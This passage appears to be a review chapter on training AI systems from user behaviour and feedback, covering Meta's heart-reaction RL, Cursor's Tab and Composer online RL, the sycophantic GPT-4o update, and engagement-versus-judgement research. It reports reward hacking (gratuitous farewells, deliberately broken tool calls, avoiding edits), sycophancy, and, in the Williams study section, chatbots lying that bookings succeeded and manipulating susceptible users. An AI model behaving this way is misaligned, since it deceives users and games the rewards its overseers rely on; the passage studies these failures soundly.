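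A reward model that read only the text predicted the workers' preferences with an accuracy of 55%, hardly better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 53% without any training on these data. The answers came from good models and the workers didn't know the topics well, so there were few obvious mistakes to judge by. A model that used the mouse and gaze records reached 64%, relying on measures such as how long workers spent on each answer and how far down they read.

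The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including the ones they tested the model on. Accuracy was 61% when they used every feature, which avoids this problem. The sample is also small, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

Mouse movements were more useful than gaze. Removing the gaze data lowered accuracy from 64% to 63%, while removing the mouse data lowered it to 61%. One reason is that people have to scroll through long answers, so the mouse follows what they are reading. For short answers, they often leave the mouse elsewhere, and the model relied more on gaze.

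The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Scores rose by an average of 0.12 points with the text-only reward model, 0.35 with mouse data and 0.19 with both mouse and gaze data. The most accurate predictions of preferences therefore didn't produce the largest improvement. Training directly on the workers' stated preferences raised scores by only 0.11 points, but those preferences lacked the measure of confidence that the version of DPO used with the predictions takes into account.

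Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one can't score an answer that nobody has read, so after each round of training the developer has to show people new answers and record how they read them. Mouse movements are easy for a website to collect, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to collect them without asking users.

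## Training deployed assistants on reactions and accepted suggestions

Most experiments with follow-up messages reused old conversations or simulated the users. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have instead trained assistants on their own users' reactions, then tested or released the updated models among their users. All three have published accounts of what went wrong.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn more hearts. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one, but at Meta's scale that was enough data, and a heart is clearly positive. New users who gave hearts were also more likely to be active in their second week, and this link was stronger than the one for thumbs up. The analysis controlled for how much people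 used the chatbot on their first day, but it can't show that answers that earn hearts make people come back, because people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

The researchers trained a smaller Llama model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, given the prompt and up to ten turns of conversation. A million random examples would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the number to 100,000, or 10%. This multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111 for every answer, so the predicted probabilities are much too high, but the ranking of the answers stays the same.

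Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, so the reward model learned when people react as well as what they like. Hearts were common in friendly chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them at the end of a conversation. They rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model gave low scores even to correct refusals. It also distinguished poorly between true and false answers.

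#### Mixing three rewards

Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two others, trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety. Each scored answers to its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the language model wrote four answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

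Before this training, the researchers checked the heart model against ten earlier chatbots that Meta had not trained directly to earn hearts. They compared the model's average score for each chatbot's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten chatbots, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99.

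They then ran an A/B test of the three new versions, with at least a million prompts each:

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

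Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score changes the percentages without changing the preferences the scores predict. If the scores are on the usual scale, the larger loss, 0.25, means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

#### Learning to say goodbye

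In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart. People tend to react at the end of a good conversation, so the farewell may have had little to do with the heart. But the language model could earn a higher reward by writing farewells, such as "Bye! Sending Love!", whether or not the conversation was over. One user who typed gibberish got a goodbye after every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

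The researchers found visible reward hacking only in the version with a weight of 0.3. But farewells nearly tripled with a weight of 0.1, so the two versions seem to differ only in degree.

The problem arose because hearts are an incomplete measure of a good answer, not because the heart model failed to predict them. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, within the margins of error of the real gains. The helpfulness model might have penalised a pointless goodbye, but it scored answers to a different set of prompts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

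### Accepted suggestions at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor is now part of SpaceX and the product is called Grok Build. The editor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Unlike a missing heart reaction, an ignored suggestion is fairly good evidence that the programmer didn't want it, because the editor has a record of what it displayed.

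Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

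Training uses a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the model's parameters to raise its average reward J:

∇J = average of R · ∇ln π(a | s).

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion or none), π(a | s) is the probability of that action, and R is the reward. Each step makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The formula holds only if the actions come from the current model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and collect new reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours.

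The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement was in showing them fewer suggestions they didn't want.

### Retraining an agent every five hours

Cursor later applied this approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has four steps:

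1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Update all of the model's weights.
4. Test the new version on a set of coding tasks, and release it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

A cycle takes about five hours, which is possible because users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Longer tasks will make feedback rarer, but Jackson and colleagues expect it to be clearer because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

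Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor measures whether users are satisfied. One measure is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. Another uses a language model to judge satisfaction from the user's next message. Moving on to a new feature suggests the work was good, and pasting in an error report suggests it wasn't.

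In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

#### Deliberately broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

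Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A valid call then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing because training discards the example. Training therefore makes valid calls on such tasks less likely, which can shift probability to broken calls even though they are never rewarded, much as DPO can shift it to unjudged answers. Cursor solved this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

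#### Questions instead of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. On difficult requests, it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of editing. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured them even when the request was clear.

The rule resembles the one for Tab, where showing nothing also earns 0. Users don't ask for Tab suggestions, so they lose little when none appears. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug loses time if it only replies with a question, and the reward didn't account for that. In a simple version of this rule, the model would still edit whenever success was likely enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the actual reward kept the incentive to avoid edits from ever reversing, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.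 They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of edits, but haven't published the exact formula.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had by default. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

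OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the shift toward flattery larger, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

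Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, the candid answer wins by 1.06 to 0.94. If a second change effectively adds another 0.3 to that weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.18 to 1.12.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

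Before release, the update scored well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people give flattery a thumbs up, a test that counts those ratings will favour it, as the training did.

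Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates. It planned to revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, but didn't say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

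### Comparing the safeguards

Combining a reward based on users' reactions with other rewards helps only if the other rewards are strong enough to outweigh the flaws in those reactions. Meta's heart experiment and the GPT-4o update both used other rewards, but these did not prevent the problem.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a second Meta project, gave users' reactions a smaller role in training chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers used annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They used predictions of users' behaviour only to help choose answers for supervised fine-tuning, because they had concluded that these predictions were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, as with the hearts. They also tended to react to the final answer rather than to clarifying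 questions, so a model trained to predict their reactions favoured long answers over questions. Cursor's reward had the opposite error and led to too many questions.

Fresh data keeps the reward model relevant as the language model changes. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models judged 72.5% of comparisons correctly in the latest batch of its training data, but only 57.2% in the next batch, less than a month later. In an A/B test, training on prompts from recent conversations instead of older ones raised use per active user by 10.6%. But fresh data doesn't correct a bad reward rule. Cursor's data almost always came from the current model, and both of its cases of reward hacking still happened. Frequent retraining can make such a problem grow faster, although it also lets the company correct it sooner.

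Release tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. Together, these should detect both an agent that asks too much and one that edits too readily. OpenAI had no comparable test for flattery before the GPT-4o update.

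Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody predicted if it tracks something other than the reward. Cursor found the questions by watching how often Composer edited code. The company also has alerts for unusual increases in tool errors, which might catch a rise in broken calls.

Nie and colleagues' reward model scored the twelfth version of their chatbot above the previous one 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a sign of overfitting. The three later versions stayed within this limit and did better, but one failure is weak evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%.

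Correcting the reward may not be enough either. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the language model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They therefore also clean the prompts.

### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

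Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, they argue, while real users will object because they are trying to get something done. They add that if the reward accurately measures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but reward hacking happens because the reward doesn't accurately measure what users want.

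The twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot supports the argument. The reward model scored it highly, and only the live test showed that people used it less. The public release of GPT-4o also exposed a problem that internal tests had missed.

The heart experiment is evidence against it. Real users gave 28% more hearts to the version that said goodbye too often, so that version looked best in the live test on the measure it was trained to raise. GPT-4o's flattery also did well with real users in the A/B test. People's immediate reactions didn't count against the behaviour in either case. The next section covers the separate question of whether people approve of what they react to.

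Cursor's own cases give the claim only limited support. Composer was already working with real users when it learned both tricks, and the company discovered the avoidance of edits through its own monitoring, not through complaints. Simulated training can also expose more than the argument implies. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor noticed that the model had started to put long chains of reasoning in code comments or to ignore every tool but the terminal, and it added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor also reported unexpected reward hacking in the synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5.

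The claim is most plausible for coding, where a bad edit often causes an error that the user notices and reports. It is much weaker for conversation, because a person who enjoys a flattering answer has no reason to complain. Even in coding, users can't object to a flaw they haven't found, such as a security hole in a program that otherwise works. If they keep the code, the log records the suggestion as a success.

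## When behaviour and considered judgement disagree

Suppose a company has removed every source of error described so far: it knows what each person saw, nobody clicks by accident, and its reward has no loopholes. Its records would then show exactly what people choose, but people sometimes choose things they would rather not have. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

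### Two selves in one record

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person scrolling through posts as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each post, the impulsive self continues to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Until she has had enough, a post is worth v to her on average, and after that it is worth nothing. Every post also costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. She therefore wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts, which cost her W each:

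average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, she doesn't open the app. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

| Chance p that impulse carries her on | Average session, in posts | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

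If a company tested increasingly gripping posts, each change would make the app worse by the user's own valuation, but the company would see her sessions get longer until she suddenly quit.

The company can't detect this from session length alone. If it had found posts that hold her genuine interest for longer, raising q to 0.875 with p at 0, the average session would also be 8 posts, but it would be worth 8 to her instead of 2. Time spent can mislead even without impulses. A long series of thin instructional videos might have v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, so she watches 10 and gains 2. A shorter, better series would have taken 5 videos and been worth 5.

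Gripping posts may also be more enjoyable, so they aren't always bad for her. If v = 2 + 0.8p, for example, the session is worth most to her at p = 0.5, where its value is 6. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very gripping and all of it has about the same value per item.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a judgement about which preferences should count, and no behavioural data could confirm it. Someone might reasonably think an evening of silly videos was well spent even though she had planned to read.

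### Twitter's ranking and stated preferences

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of preference in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

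Readers rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side.

Yet people use Twitter much more with the algorithm. Users whom Twitter kept on a mostly chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a 2022 paper cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The algorithm therefore changed behaviour a lot but barely changed how much people said they wanted the tweets. The conflict was clearest over politics; for tweets in general, participants didn't prefer the chronological feed either.

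Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Following considered judgement may serve readers better than following impulse without making politics less hostile. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without attacks on the other side, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side. This part of the study was exploratory, and the feed could include civil tweets from opponents only if there were some among the twenty or so available.

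### How people rate flattering and demanding assistants

With chatbots, the disagreement can appear within explicit feedback, because people may sincerely rate an answer highly and still be worse off for having read it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also about 13% more willing to return for similar advice.

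Nobody else judged the real conflicts, so some of these people may have been right not to apologise. But the effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used invented conflicts based on cases where most people had blamed the person asking.

The study had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026) found some support for this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to flatter gently, and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth was given only the task. In the study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

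Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the default. The default was already quite agreeable. When a user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, it was 59.6% accurate, compared with 81.9% for the accurate version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

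The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, so the accurate version, which got lower ratings, didn't measurably improve the writing. Naveed and Fain could have missed a small improvement, because each study had only about 50 people per version.

People may also want something other than accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. If they wanted company, this may have been a good choice. But a developer would be wrong to treat it as evidence of good advice, as OpenAI in effect did before withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update.

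Telling people that a chatbot flatters them may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what participants thought of the chatbot without changing its effect on them.

#### A writing assistant that asked for more effort

Users can also mark down useful help in their ratings. For *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft Research had 297 people each write two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, a random half had to work through panels of questions about who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to divide up the task before the assistant wrote a draft. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

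| First brief | With panels | Without panels |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |

A language model scored the first briefs written with the panels 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Human raters, who read a sample of the briefs, put the gain at 0.44 points. But they saw the original formatting, and the briefs written with the panels had more headings, which may have made them look better. Although their briefs scored higher, people who had the panels rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a scale from 1 to 5.

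That rating isn't necessarily a mistake. The panels added 11 minutes for what may have been a small improvement, and many people wouldn't find that worthwhile. But the rating left out later benefits. The same people wrote better second briefs without the panels, by 0.07 points as scored by the language model. Three days later, 65% of them remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, although only about half of the participants answered that survey. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, so these results need replication. A company that chose features by helpfulness ratings would have removed the panels before these benefits appeared.

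*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) found a similar pattern among 110 people who rated an AI's prompts for writing about gratitude. Those who liked more of the prompts tended to have a more pleasant experience (a correlation of 0.33), but liking them was not significantly correlated with changes in well-being. The test was weak because people liked about 87% of the prompts, so they differed little in how many they liked.

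### Earning approval by influencing users

So far the person's preferences have stayed fixed while the system learned them. But a system that learns from reactions can also get better reactions by changing those preferences. Suppose a news app shows a woman one story a day, and she likes half of the stories in a varied feed. If it showed her only stories about one scandal, she would like 40% of them for the first ten days, but by then she would be so absorbed that she would like 80% of the rest. The varied feed gets more likes over ten days (5 compared with 4), but the scandal gets more over 100 days (76 compared with 50). A program that maximises likes over the longer period will therefore learn to make her care about the scandal, if it happens to try this and detects the effect.

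A chatbot can also earn approval by finding the users who are easiest to please. Suppose 98% of its users give a thumbs up to 70% of honest answers about a harmful plan and to 5% of encouraging ones. The other 2% give a thumbs up to 20% of honest answers and 90% of encouraging ones. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs up 69.0% of the time, while one that encourages only the 2% gets 70.4%. An A/B test would show a slight improvement, and most users would notice no change.

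Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated both problems in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on good and bad ratings from users played by other language models.

- In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
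- In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks.
- In a third, users wanted support for a harmful habit. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It recognised them from descriptions of their character, and the result held even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

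Common safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the third setting, though it improved the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity. Discarding conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage trips instead, which is harder to detect. When made to write out its reasoning, a trained model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

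Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward these behaviours, and they call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. It also didn't confirm the suggestion from the news example that longer horizons make things worse, since training over up to ten steps was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The researchers expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer.

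### The case for behaviour

Companies should not rely only on asking people what they want. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, and much of their evidence favours using behaviour. Ranking by predicted engagement makes people spend more time on a platform and return more often, and these effects last for months or years. Returning is a more deliberate choice than continuing to scroll. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to return, but that decision shows only that the app is worth opening, since the woman in the table above opens it whether a session is worth 5 or 1 to her.

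Surveys have serious problems of their own. Companies can show them for only a tiny share of posts, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Answers also depend heavily on wording. Platforms got quite different results when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger other people, perhaps because people would rather attribute anger to others. Platforms also struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales.

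People may also report the preferences they would like to have. Someone who asks for more documentaries and then watches comedies every night may be giving in to impulse, or may never have wanted the documentaries much.

A company can also choose a survey question for the answers it produces. According to former Facebook employees, the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but it makes the survey a less independent check on the company's judgement.

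### Combining behaviour with judgement

Companies can use a small number of survey answers to correct a large amount of behavioural data. They usually survey a random sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict the answers, and add its predictions to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop ran such surveys. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is weak for any single post but can still help when a feed ranks thousands. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

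Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where engagement can be trusted. If people in the earlier example say they want to see 5 posts per session but see 8, the extra 3 imply that p is 0.75. The company could then rely less on session length for that kind of content. But it shouldn't simply minimise regretted time, because people who never open an app don't regret using it.

Waiting longer before judging a change also helps. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Companies usually run launch tests for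 one or two weeks, which would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

Even so, these delayed outcomes measure use, not well-being. They wouldn't penalise a flattering chatbot if people keep coming back for the flattery. In the news example, a long horizon also rewards the system for changing the user. Measuring well-being directly is difficult because ranking changes usually move it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after the company made a major change to its ranking.

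Some researchers try to separate utility from engagement within the model. Milli and colleagues describe two such methods. One uses passive behaviour, such as watching a video, only as far as it predicts what people say they want. The other, by Agarwal and colleagues, infers utility from when people return to a platform, on the theory that they keep scrolling on impulse but come back for lasting value. That theory fails if people return out of habit or because of notifications. According to Milli and colleagues, the assumption that such methods make people better off is largely untested.

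Finally, users can say what they want through direct controls such as "see less like this". On most platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users touched any control other than following accounts, although one platform raised use as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find. Feedback from those few users can still improve the feed for everyone. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the X that hides a post, and used the model in ranking. Users' survey ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. Because groups can use the same buttons to bury their opponents' posts, some platforms limit how much these signals count.

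Even a setting that someone deliberately controls can be hard to interpret. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% turned the option on, but 35% left it on when it was the default.
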